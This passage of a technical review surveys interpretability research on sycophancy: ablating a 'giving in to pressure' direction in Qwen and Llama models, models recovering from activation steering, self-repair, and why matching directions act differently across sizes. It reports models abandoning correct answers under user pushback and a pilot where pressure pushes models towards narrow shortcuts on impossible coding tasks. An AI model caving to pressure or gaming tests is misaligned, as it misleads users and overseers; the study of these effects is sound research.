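But most of the decline comes from the recovery rate. Llama 3.1 8B flips almost as often as Llama 3.2 1B but recovers more than three times as often, perhaps because a larger model is more likely to have the right answer as its second guess. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of resistance to pressure. The flip rate is a better one, and it rises before it falls in both families.

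### Removing the direction

To test whether the models use the direction, Aamir and Bin Adil ablated it in the ordinary way, subtracting the component along it at every layer. They tested the models on questions not used to find the direction, and compared only those where the model's first answer was correct both with and without the ablation.

| Model | AUROC | Questions | Flip rate before | Change, in points | 95% interval |
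|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 97 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 177 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.778 | 150 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

In Qwen 2.5 7B, flips fell by about 27%, from 17.8% to 13.0%. Abandonments hardly changed, so the model kept more of its answers instead of giving evasive replies. Nearly three quarters of the flips remained, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed most refusals by ablating the refusal direction.

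Aamir and Bin Adil use Qwen 2.5 1.5B as a negative control. They reason that if removing any direction could change a model's answers, removing the 1.5B model's rejected direction should have done so. This is weak evidence about the 7B model, which might respond to almost any ablation. To rule this out, they would need to remove random directions from the 7B model itself.

Such controls can produce surprisingly large changes. In a similar test of giving in, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, added random vectors to the attention heads of Llama 3.2 3B, and the flip rate fell from 51.7% to 42.7%. That was nearly twice the drop in Qwen 2.5 7B, but their test was small enough that much of the drop could be noise.

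### Does a better probe predict a larger effect?

Aamir and Bin Adil argue that the further a direction's probe score is above the gate, the more removing the direction matters. Three models are weak evidence for a rule, and the effects don't follow the order of the scores. As the score rises from 0.632 to 0.710 to 0.778, the change in flips goes from −2.1 to +1.4 to −4.8 points. The pattern appears only if the first two changes are both treated as zero.

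The 1.5B result doesn't support that reading, because its interval includes a drop of 4.8 points, the size of the effect at 7B. The estimated drop is 2.7 points larger at 7B than at 1.5B, with a 95% interval from about −2.6 to 8.0, so the experiment doesn't establish a difference between the two sizes. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) shows that the mistake in the oxytocin experiment can happen even with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. The p-values here are about 0.3 at 1.5B and 0.01 at 7B.

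Measuring the effects in proportion to the starting rates helps the claim slightly. A 27% cut in the 1.5B model would be 6.5 points, just outside that model's interval. But the cut at 7B could be anywhere from about 7% to 47%, so this doesn't show a difference between the two models either.

The 1.5B test was also rather small. Judging by the width of its interval, it had about a 65% chance of detecting a true drop of 4.8 points. About 140 questions would have raised that chance to the usual target of 80%. Researchers can do this kind of calculation before an experiment with *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models.

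Llama 3.1 8B is different because its interval excludes a drop of 4.8 points. Its effect differs from that of Qwen 2.5 7B by 6.2 points, with an interval from about 1.3 to 11.1. This is the only clear difference in causal effect, and it is between two models of almost the same size.

Qwen 2.5 14B would have been a useful fourth case. It passed the gate, so the pre-registered plan required an ablation, but Aamir and Bin Adil postponed it under a spending limit they had also set in advance. They predict the ablation will have no effect, because the model's score of 0.720 is close to Llama's 0.710. A clear drop in flips would be strong evidence against their rule.

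Genadi and colleagues provide a counterexample from a different design. In Gemma 3 4B, a residual-stream probe identified giving in with 99.6% accuracy, but steering with its direction barely changed the flip rate, which was 41.2% with steering and 40.7% without. Steering selected attention heads lowered the rate to 34.4%. These percentages are consistent with a test of fewer than 100 correct first answers, so the improvement may be only about four flips. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering the heads lowered the rate much more, from 51.7% to 25.0%. The 99.6% isn't directly comparable with the 0.778 because their example conversations include the model's second answer, which may make giving in easier to detect than it is before the model gives that answer.

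*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) suggests one reason for such mismatches. It splits activations into features and separates those that only the probe uses from those that the model uses too. Removing the shared features changed the model's output much more often than removing an equal number of probe-only features. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. Two probes with the same score could therefore differ greatly in the share of their features that the model also uses.

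### Why Qwen and Llama might differ

The gap in probe score between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B is modest, and some of it may come from the wording of the objections. Each question appears once with each type of objection, so a flip and a hold on the same question always involve different types. If a model usually gives in to plain doubt and usually resists emotional appeals, a direction that only detects plain doubt will predict flips, even on new questions. Neither leaving out questions nor shuffling the labels reveals this problem.

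Qwen 2.5 7B is especially vulnerable to the problem. It flipped under plain doubt but not under emotional appeal on 49 questions, and did the reverse on 15. In its first layer, 57% of attention heads predicted flips better than their shuffled-label threshold, compared with 22% in Llama 3.1 8B. Heads that early have barely processed the conversation, so they are probably responding to the wording.

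Aamir and Bin Adil checked whether the original direction only detected wording by building a separate direction for each of the four types of objection. If it did, the four directions should have had little in common. All the cosine similarities between them were positive, but they ranged from 0.10 to 0.50 in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 0.35 to 0.49 in Llama 3.1 8B. The weakest in Qwen involved emotional appeals, which produced only 11 flips. Qwen's higher probe score therefore doesn't clearly mean that it has the better direction for giving in.

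Llama 3.1 8B may also have other ways of producing the same behaviour. That would explain why removing the direction had no clear effect, even though adding a difference-in-means direction in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) made the same model agree more with users' false claims. Adding such a direction had the same effect in a 4B and a 30B Qwen 3 model. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that ablating a single probe direction is not a test of necessity.

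Other work on models of this size suggests that Llama's representation is hard to isolate. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that steering on factual questions is weaker and less regular in Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma 3 12B. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, finds that Llama 3 8B represents agreeing with a user's error separately from agreeing with a fact, but that the steering direction can't change one without the other.

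A less interesting possible explanation is the software used for the ablations. Llama 3.1 8B got stuck in repetition loops in 13% of conversations with this software, compared with under 1% with the software used for the main behavioural tests. The loops were equally common with and without ablation, so they don't favour either condition, but the model was not behaving normally.

### Small models under other designs

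The finding that there is no usable direction below 7B applies to one method of looking for it. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studied whether twelve models, from 1.5B to 72B, agree with a user who states a false belief. In every model, many of the attention heads that responded most to a user's error also responded most to false statements in general. Switching off these shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its rate of agreement from 28% to 81%, while its factual accuracy stayed about the same.

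A probe that Pandey trained on this kind of agreement could also identify false statements, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B, but only 0.61 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The 1.5B Qwen model may therefore be a weak case even among small models. Removing Pandey's heads has the opposite effect to removing Aamir and Bin Adil's direction because the heads signal that the user is wrong, while the direction signals that the model is about to give in. Both kinds of direction are called a "sycophancy direction".

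In *Belief Without Justification*, Noël found an even more concentrated mechanism in ten of eleven models between 1B and 14B. Weakening the main component of a single MLP weight matrix lowered sycophancy by 31 to 77 points. This intervention changes the model's weights rather than its activations, so it may affect something that a direction at the last token misses.

### What else changes with size

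The three Llama models are not independent. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company made the 1B and 3B models by cutting parts out of Llama 3.1 8B, then trained them to match the predictions of the 8B and 70B models. The small models may have inherited their representations from the large one, which would make a direction look more stable across sizes than it would be in models trained separately. But the cutting may also have damaged a direction that a 3B model trained from scratch would have developed. The two Llama models in Bhattarai and Alhanai's steering study are related in the same way, which may be why their best layers were at nearly the same depth. Alibaba trained each Qwen 2.5 model separately, so that family gives a cleaner comparison.

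Later training can change a direction's causal role even when model size stays the same. Llama 3.1 70B and 3.3 70B share their original weights but differ in the training that followed. Pandey found that agreement with false beliefs fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one, but the effect of removing the sycophancy direction grew from 10.5 to 27 percentage points. The extra room to rise from a lower starting rate doesn't explain this growth, because the effect also grew on a log-odds scale, from about 0.4 to 2.5 logits if those rates were the starting points for the ablations. When two chat models differ in size, a change caused by later training can therefore be mistaken for an effect of scale.

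The direction is also harder to find in models that give in less often, because they provide fewer examples. Qwen 2.5 14B flipped least often, which left 123 flips and 61 matched questions for fitting its direction. Aamir and Bin Adil suggest that this could explain why it scored below the 7B model. The number of examples can't fully explain the scores, since Llama 3.2 1B had 84 matched questions and the lowest score of all. But the shortage will get worse in models that rarely give in. At a flip rate of 2%, 1,200 conversations would yield only 24 flips, and a failed gate would be weak evidence about the model. Researchers can add questions until each model has enough flips, or refit the smaller models' directions on an equally small sample and measure how far their scores fall.

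Rare flips also leave less room for an intervention to help. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.75 between the starting rate of sycophancy and how much steering reduced it. Limited room for improvement can't explain the ablation results, where the model with the lowest starting rate had the largest drop, but it could hide an effect at 14B.

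Rounding is a less obvious problem. Developers usually run models with 16-bit numbers to save memory. When Aamir and Bin Adil compared the two common 16-bit formats with 32-bit arithmetic on the same model, 10% to 12% of the conversations received a different label. If one label in ten switched at random between flip and hold, a true drop of 4.8 points would shrink to 3.8. The wrong labels would also make the fitted direction less accurate at separating flips from holds, and more so in some models than in others.

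*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens. When a model's two most likely next tokens are nearly tied, rounding can determine which one the model picks, and all later tokens may then change. Switching between the two 16-bit formats changed the output on 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the switch changed whether the final answer was correct on 19% of mathematics problems. The models whose output changed on every prompt included Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B, both of which Aamir and Bin Adil used for ablation.

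They avoided the problem by running everything in 32-bit arithmetic, which *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also recommends for reproducible results. But 32-bit numbers take twice the memory of 16-bit ones, which limited the study to models of up to about 14 billion parameters on a single processor.

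## Models that recover from steering

A model can recover from steering or ablation in two ways. Its later layers may undo part of the disturbance while the model computes a single token. The model may also return to the topic later in its answer, once its own off-topic text is part of its input. If large and small models differ in how much they recover, a direction's causal role can seem to change with model size when only the recovery has changed.

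### Restarting in the middle of an answer

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied recovery that shows in the text. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while boosting a feature for body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then announced that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability. The steering was on the whole time. They call this endogenous steering resistance (ESR), and they tested for it in five chat models:

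1. Take 38 how-to questions and pair them with random features from a sparse autoencoder, leaving out features that the question would normally activate.
2. For each feature, find the strength at which the model's first attempts score about 30 out of 100 for answering the question.
3. Add the feature's direction at one layer for every token the model generates.
4. Have another model split each answer wherever the text openly starts again, and score every attempt.

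An answer counts as ESR if the model restarts and its last attempt scores higher than its first. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 answers and improved in roughly half of those, which gives an ESR rate of 3.8%. The rates for Llama 3.1 8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 were all below 1%.

Setting the steering strength separately for each feature matters a lot. When McKenzie and colleagues used one strength for all features, the 70B model's rate never rose above 1.0%, because that strength turned some answers into gibberish and barely affected others.

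Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 answers, so the restarts are a response to steering. The restarts don't depend on sparse autoencoders, since steering the 70B model with vectors built from random Wikipedia articles produced an ESR rate of 3.6%.

### Starting again and staying on topic

A restart could mean that the model detects the interference in its activations, or only that it detects that its text is off topic. To separate these, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers and gave them to the unsteered 70B model as the start of its own reply. The model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of the restarts improved the answer. With steering on, it restarted on the same questions in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

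Reading off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart. Steering seems to make restarts rarer and less successful. However, the comparison exaggerates the difference in frequency, because the test required long off-topic passages and so excluded questions where the steered model had restarted early.

Why the model stays on topic after restarting is harder to explain, because the steering continues. The on-topic text it has written since the restart might be enough to keep it there. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 ESR episodes. Steered answers without a supplied opening scored 8.7 for relevance. When the researchers supplied an on-topic opening as long as the text after the restart, the steered continuation scored 30.4. The text the model wrote after its own restart scored 54.5. On-topic text thus accounts for about half of the improvement, and they do not determine what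 produces the rest.

Selection may explain some of this difference. An episode counts as ESR only if the restart improved the answer, so the 54.5 comes only from successful restarts. The continuations in the other two groups were not selected this way. Including the failed restarts, which are about half of the total, would make the comparison fairer.

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features involved in restarting. They found 26 that responded differently depending on whether an answer was paired with the right question or the wrong one. Setting these features to zero lowered the ESR rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing equally active random features raised it to 4.2%, which is within the margin of error. The 26 features evidently contribute, but most restarts happen without them. On 20 new questions, removing them cut ESR answers from 12 to 9 out of about 240, but these counts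 are too small to confirm the effect.

### Does the recovery come from size?

The evidence that ESR grows with size comes from one model. The Gemma family shows no clear trend up to 27B, and McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and training. *Endogenous Steering Resistance* (Hodgeson, 2026), a company announcement of the study, makes a stronger claim, citing "evidence it scales with model size". *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reasonably treats the result as an early warning and asks for experiments on larger models.

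The 70B model also had more layers in which to recover. McKenzie and colleagues steered it at 41% of its depth, which left 47 layers after the intervention. They steered the other models at 48% to 62% of their depth, which left 10 to 24. They chose the 70B model's layer partly because it gave more interpretable ESR, and for Gemma 2 27B they picked whichever of two layers produced more ESR. They don't report choosing layers this way for the three smallest models.

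The method counts only open restarts, so it misses cases where a small model drifts back to the question without comment. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that looked for gradual recovery, but its scores were far too high. A person gave an average of 3.3 out of 10 to answers that the judge had rated 8 or more.

The gap could therefore partly reflect a habit of writing "wait, that's not right", which can easily be changed. An instruction to stop when going off topic raised Llama 3.3 70B's restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%. Training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but the share of restarts that helped stayed about the same. The two models also differ in their chat training. Running the experiment on Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same pretrained weights as Llama 3.3 70B, would help separate the effect of training from that of size.

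Even in the 70B model, open restarts are too rare to explain a large drop in the effect of steering. If every ESR answer had gone from 0 to 100, the average score would have risen by only 3.8 points. Restarts can't explain the weaker steering of refusal in the larger Llama 2 models at all, because those models only had to choose one letter.

Restarts may also be rarer when the steering targets values. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test this. They chose concrete features because models have trouble recognising steering towards abstract ones as abnormal. Tradition and caution are abstract, and an answer that leans towards either can still be on topic.

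### Self-repair within a single token

Models can also recover with no visible sign, as when backup components compensate for one that an experimenter has removed. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) named one form of it after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

"The Hydra Effect" compares two measurements in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. The direct effect is how much a layer's output itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the experimenter replaces the layer's output with its output from another prompt and lets the later layers respond. On 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since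 losing a layer should also disrupt the layers that rely on it.

Two changes offset part of the loss. A later attention layer contributed more than usual, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less. These changes were strongest in the middle layers, where they offset about 70% of the loss. The model repaired itself this way even though it had been trained without dropout, a method that switches off parts of a network at random during training and that some researchers had suspected was the cause of self-repair.

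In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same thing for single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several model families and sizes. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied widely from one token to the next, and removing a head sometimes raised the logit.

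Some of this recovery comes from rescaling. Removing a head's output often shortens the residual stream vector, and the final rescaling step then magnifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

### Backups or counterweights

A component that seems to repair damage may be doing what it always does, not reacting to the damage. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit, and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response to that signal. Removing the early component also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though no new mechanism has become active.

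Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair is generally of this kind. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They weakened and then reversed the signal in these neurons step by step, and measured how the contributions of 81 later directions changed. For 68 of the directions, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the signal, whereas the contribution of a backup that switches on should stay flat and then jump. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights, which pushed against the neurons' signal.

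Setting a neuron to zero therefore changes the signal by a different amount in each model, which makes models hard to compare. Suppose that in one model a neuron has a value of 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. The signal is zero at the midpoint, 4. Setting the neuron to 0 goes past the value for the false statement and leaves a signal twice as strong as normal in the opposite direction. If the two values in another model are 1 and −3, the midpoint is −1, and setting the neuron to 0 leaves half of the original signal in place. The counterweights in the two models will respond by different amounts even if they are equally strong.

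Layers also counteract each other in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen 2, the two contributions tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both contributions are the same length, the second layer cancels about a fifth of the first. The correction also grew with the strength of the earlier layer's output. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is why steering vectors need to be so large, since the next layer may partly cancel an added vector as it does any other contribution. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) similarly proposes that successive layers pull a steered activation back towards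 values that occur naturally.

### Self-repair from 410M to 12B

If self-repair grew with size, it could explain why steering or ablation sometimes has less effect in a larger model. In the most direct test, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found that self-repair instead shrank with size. They used a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. In six Pythia models, they ablated the heads that retrieve the name, adjusting the ablation so that each model lost about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then measured how far the correct name's lead over the wrong one actually fell.

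They repeated the test while freezing two groups of heads at their normal outputs. One group had compensated most for the damage, and the other normally lowers the right name's score. The table's figures are in logits, and a negative fall means the lead grew.

| Pythia model | Direct contribution lost | Fall in the lead | Fall with the heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
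| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models made up for the whole loss, and the three larger ones made up for between a third and a half of it. When the responding heads are frozen, the damage is visible at every size. Someone who looked only at the fall in the lead would wrongly conclude that the retrieval heads do nothing up to 1.4B and become important at 2.8B.

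The source of the repair also changed. At 410M, about two thirds of it came from the suppressing heads suppressing the correct name less. At 12B, these heads suppress the name much less to begin with, so there is less suppression to remove.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend when they damaged the heads by rounding their weights to 4 bits. In OPT, another model family, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 41% at 125M parameters to 98% at 6.7B. But all of this evidence comes from one task with templated sentences and one trained model at each size. Retrieving a name is also very different from refusing a request, so self-repair of a value representation might increase or decrease with size.

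### Telling a weak representation from a compensated one

Suppose steering changes a large model's answers less than a small model's. For each of three possible explanations, the table shows what to expect in the large model if only that one applies.

| Measurement in the large model | The direction matters less | Later layers compensate | The model recovers as it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the next token | Small | Small | Large |
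| Effect on the next token, with responding parts frozen | Small | Large | Large |
| Effect over the whole answer | Small | Small | Small |

Comparing steering's effect on the next token with its effect on the whole answer identifies recovery in the text. For example, Kazei's steered Qwen model opened every answer like a refusal, then usually went back to answering. A stricter test gives the steered and unsteered models the same fixed text and compares their predictions at each position. Because the text is fixed, the steered model can't recover in response to its own mistakes. If steering's effect persists on fixed text but fades in answers the model writes freely, the recovery depends on what the model has written.

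Freezing the parts that respond can reveal compensation in later layers, but can also exaggerate it. In the 2.8B Pythia model, the fall with frozen heads was twice the direct contribution lost, probably because Gupta and colleagues froze the heads that had helped but not the ones that made things worse. As a control, they also froze heads that hardly respond. A comparison of value representations would need the same control at every model size.

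Comparing direct and total effects, as McGrath and colleagues did, works only near the end of the network. Early layers have almost no direct effect on the output, even when removing them does great damage. Most value directions come from the middle layers, where a small direct effect is weak evidence about their importance.

Another option is to remove the compensating parts as well. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this in GPT-2 small on the same two-names task. Removing the three main heads that copy the name lowered the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

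Their method can also find backups that nobody has identified yet. It measures the effect of removing each head twice, once in the intact model and once after the main heads are gone, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows:

growth = effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it in the intact model

A head that matters equally in both cases scores zero, however important it is. Gong and colleagues removed the main heads, then froze the eight highest-scoring heads at their normal outputs, and the lead fell by a further 0.90 logits. Freezing eight random heads instead lowered it by 0.27, with a wide margin of error.

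The number of backups to remove may depend on the model. In the Pythia experiment, 90% of the helpful response came from 9 heads at 410M, 1 head at 1B and 34 heads at 12B. Removing the same number from every model could therefore expose all the compensation in one model and only part of it in another.

The same approach could test whether the direction for giving in to pressure matters in Llama 3.1 8B, where removing it had no clear effect. A researcher could remove the direction, rank the heads by how much more each one matters afterward, and then remove the top heads too. If removing both lowers the flip rate much more than removing only those heads, the direction does matter in Llama, and the heads were compensating when it alone was removed.

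## Why matching directions can have different effects on behaviour

Even without backups or recovery, the same direction can act differently in two models, because its effect depends on what the later layers do with it. For example, two toy models might differ only in their readout weights w. In both, the hidden vector h is (3, 3) for a harmful request and (−3, −3) for a harmless one, and the model refuses if its refusal score, w·h, is positive. The table shows the effect of steering or ablating along v = (1, 0) in each model.

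| Refusal score | Model A, w = (2, 0) | Model B, w = (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 6 | 6 |
| Harmless request | −6 | −6 |
| Harmless request after adding 4v | 2 | −6 |
| Harmful request after ablating v | 0 | 6 |

Adding αv changes the score by α(w·v), which is 2α in model A and zero in model B. In both models, a probe that reads h·v separates the two kinds of request perfectly. The models also refuse exactly the same requests, so neither probing nor watching their behaviour would reveal the difference.

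The difference in means would hide it too. That vector points along (1, 1), and steering or ablating along it has the same effect in both models even though they use different entries. But on an unusual request with h = (3, −3), model A refuses and model B answers.

In a real transformer, the gradient of the output with respect to h plays the role of w. This gradient changes from prompt to prompt because the later layers are nonlinear.

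### What linear networks prove

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far representation and function can come apart in a network simple enough to solve exactly. (This is not the Braun who studied unreliable steering vectors.) The network has two layers of weights and no nonlinear step:

h = W₁x

output = W₂h

Take any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ with QW₁ and replace W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. Every output stays the same, but each hidden vector h becomes Qh. For example, let Q multiply the first entry by 10. A hidden vector of (3, 3) becomes (30, 3), readout weights of (2, 2) become (0.2, 2), and the score is 12 either way. A push of length 1 along the first entry now moves the score by 0.2 instead of 2. (Equal relative doses would narrow the gap to about 1.4 against 2, without closing it.)

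The reverse is simpler. Changing W₂ alone changes the outputs and leaves every hidden vector as it was.

Braun and colleagues derived every set of weights that fits the training data as well as possible. In most of these solutions, the hidden vectors can form almost any pattern. For example, they chose weights for which the hidden vectors of items in a hierarchy formed the outline of an elephant. In the solutions that also keep the hidden activations and readout weights as small as possible, the training data fully determine how similar any two inputs look inside the network. These solutions best withstand random noise in the weights. Neither robustness to noisy inputs nor good performance on new data requires the training data to determine these similarities.

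They also used linear regression, a common way to compare representations, to predict one network's hidden activations from another's. How well this worked depended mainly on which kind of solution each network had, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function.

The proofs assume squared error, perfect training and a hidden layer at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output. Braun and colleagues did not study transformers, but they found similar freedom in a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits. They reshaped its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image.

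Half of the result holds exactly for transformers. The activations at layer 15 on a given text don't depend on the weights of any later layer. Retraining only the later layers would therefore leave every probe score and cosine similarity at layer 15 unchanged on that text, but it could completely change the effect of steering there.

The other half carries over only in part, because the residual stream can still be rotated but the rescaling steps rule out most kinds of stretching. Ordinary training also favours some solutions over others, often those with small weights. Braun and colleagues suggest that such pressures may explain why separately trained networks end up with similar representations. Two sizes of a language model may therefore be much more alike than the mathematics requires, but only interventions can show whether they are.

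### A pressure vector that reversed

Removing the direction for giving in to user pressure lowered the flip rate in Qwen 2.5 7B but had no clear effect in Llama 3.1 8B. In a small pilot in *Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026), the effect of a pressure vector changed sign between two sizes of Qwen 3.5.

Usman gave the models coding tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, then sent either a calm follow-up or one saying that only the visible tests counted and a narrow shortcut was acceptable. The pressure vector is the difference in mean activations between the two follow-ups. Usman added it at layer 23 with a coefficient of 4 while the model answered four multiple-choice prompts, and measured the probability of the shortcut.

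| Qwen 3.5 | No steering | Towards pressure | Towards calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 15.8% | 11.8% | 27.2% |
| 2B | 51.8% | 58.7% | 44.8% |

The 2B model moves in the expected direction, but the 0.8B model moves in the opposite one. Usman calls this suggestive, since four prompts may be too few to reveal a stable effect. The intervention was also relatively weaker in the smaller model, where the same coefficient was about 12% of the natural gap between calm and pressure activations (34.2), compared with about 22% of the gap in the larger model (18.2). This difference could change the size of the effect, but it doesn't easily explain why the direction reversed.

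The choice of layer might explain the reversal. Layer 23 is the last layer of the 0.8B model, so only a rescaling step and the output weights come after it. The experiment is therefore almost the same as the toy example, and the effect on the choice is roughly α times the dot product of v with the difference between the output weights for "B" and "A". The shortcut was always option B, so a letter bias like the one Tan and colleagues found could explain the reversal if the bias differed between the two models. Swapping the letters on half the prompts would test this.

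A large internal difference didn't predict a large change in behaviour either. Usman tried seven kinds of follow-up on the 0.8B model besides the calm one. A message about an urgent outage moved the activations furthest from calm (41.0), but only 3 of 20 answers used the language of shortcuts. The pressure message moved them least (24.1) and produced 11 such answers.

### Which directions reach the output

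Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break the effect of a small push into three factors. They represent a concept by a set of words that express it, and measure how much the push raises their total probability q:

change in q ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

- Capacity is how much the push changes the model's logits at all. Formally, it is the standard deviation of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability.
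- Responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)). It is highest when the concept's words already have a probability of 50%, and near zero when they have almost none or almost all of it.
- Alignment is the correlation between the logit changes and membership of the concept's words. It is negative if the push mostly favours other words.

Suppose a push has a capacity of 0.4 and an alignment of 0.5. If q is 50%, responsiveness is 0.5 and the push raises q by about 10 percentage points. If q is 2%, responsiveness is 0.14 and the push raises q by less than 3 points. The ceiling effect that Ali and colleagues suspected in Llama 2 would appear as low responsiveness. In the toy example, v has no capacity in model B.

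Shafran and Geva measured the factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each factor, they compared the top quarter of cases with the bottom quarter. Low capacity cut the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. With low alignment, steering could suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

Capacity was concentrated in very few directions. To count them, Shafran and Geva used a measure that would equal 10 if the output were equally sensitive to ten directions and insensitive to the rest. The median ranged from 23 to 47 across models, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. A probe can find a direction that detects the concept well but lies mostly outside this small set. When they restricted probes to high-capacity directions, detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while the median steering score rose by 17% in Llama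 and 118% in Gemma.

The direction that best promoted a concept also changed with the context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction taken from another context kept at most 40% of the alignment of the best direction for the current context. So even within one model, a direction's effect depends on the context.

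The four models are too close in size to show how the three factors change as models grow, but measuring them at several sizes would help explain a decline in steering. A drop in responsiveness would point to a ceiling, while a drop in capacity would mean that the later layers had become less sensitive to the direction. The formula is accurate only for small pushes. It also needs a list of words that express the concept, but a preference for tradition, for example, may affect what an answer recommends without making any particular word more likely.

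### Steering that works by another route

The pushes researchers use can be much larger than the changes that occur naturally in a model. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether effective steering puts a model into the state it would reach by itself. They used function vectors, as Da Silva and colleagues had, to make Qwen turn verbs into the past tense and Llama translate English into Spanish.

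Each prompt contained ten worked examples. The shuffled version paired the answers with the wrong words, which obscured the task. Shih and colleagues then tried to restore the right answer by altering the activation at the last token. On their scale, 0 means no improvement and 1 is the gain from copying in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later one. The comparison directions in the last two rows had the same length as the steering vector.

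| Intervention at the chosen layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in the correct prompt's activation, at this layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the steering vector, shortened to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Add one of three other meaningful directions | 0.612 to 0.665 | 0.085 at most |
| Add a random direction | 0.175 | 0.085 at most |

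Steering works in both models, but the effect depends on having the right direction in Llama and mostly doesn't in Qwen. Someone who only steered the models, without trying comparison directions, would miss this difference. Qwen's result is partly explained by two of the three comparison directions, which come from the difference between the correct and shuffled prompts and so point towards the right task. But the third is the function vector for a different task, and it worked at least as well as the right one.

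The two models come from different families and had different tasks, and Shih and colleagues chose settings where steering was strong, so the contrast isn't evidence about the effect of model size.

The full-strength vectors were also far outside the normal range, at 77 times the length of the typical difference between the correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. At natural length, they had almost no effect. Copying in the real activation at that one layer also had almost no effect, perhaps because later layers normally get the task from the examples, which were still shuffled. The large vectors don't recreate the model's normal activation at that point.

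By contrast, Shih and colleagues found strong evidence that a model computes from an internal value they edited. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track the state of a puzzle and write it down after each move. They then changed the model's internal record of one written state, leaving the text alone. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random changes of the same kind. When they swapped the next move for another, the answer changed to match.

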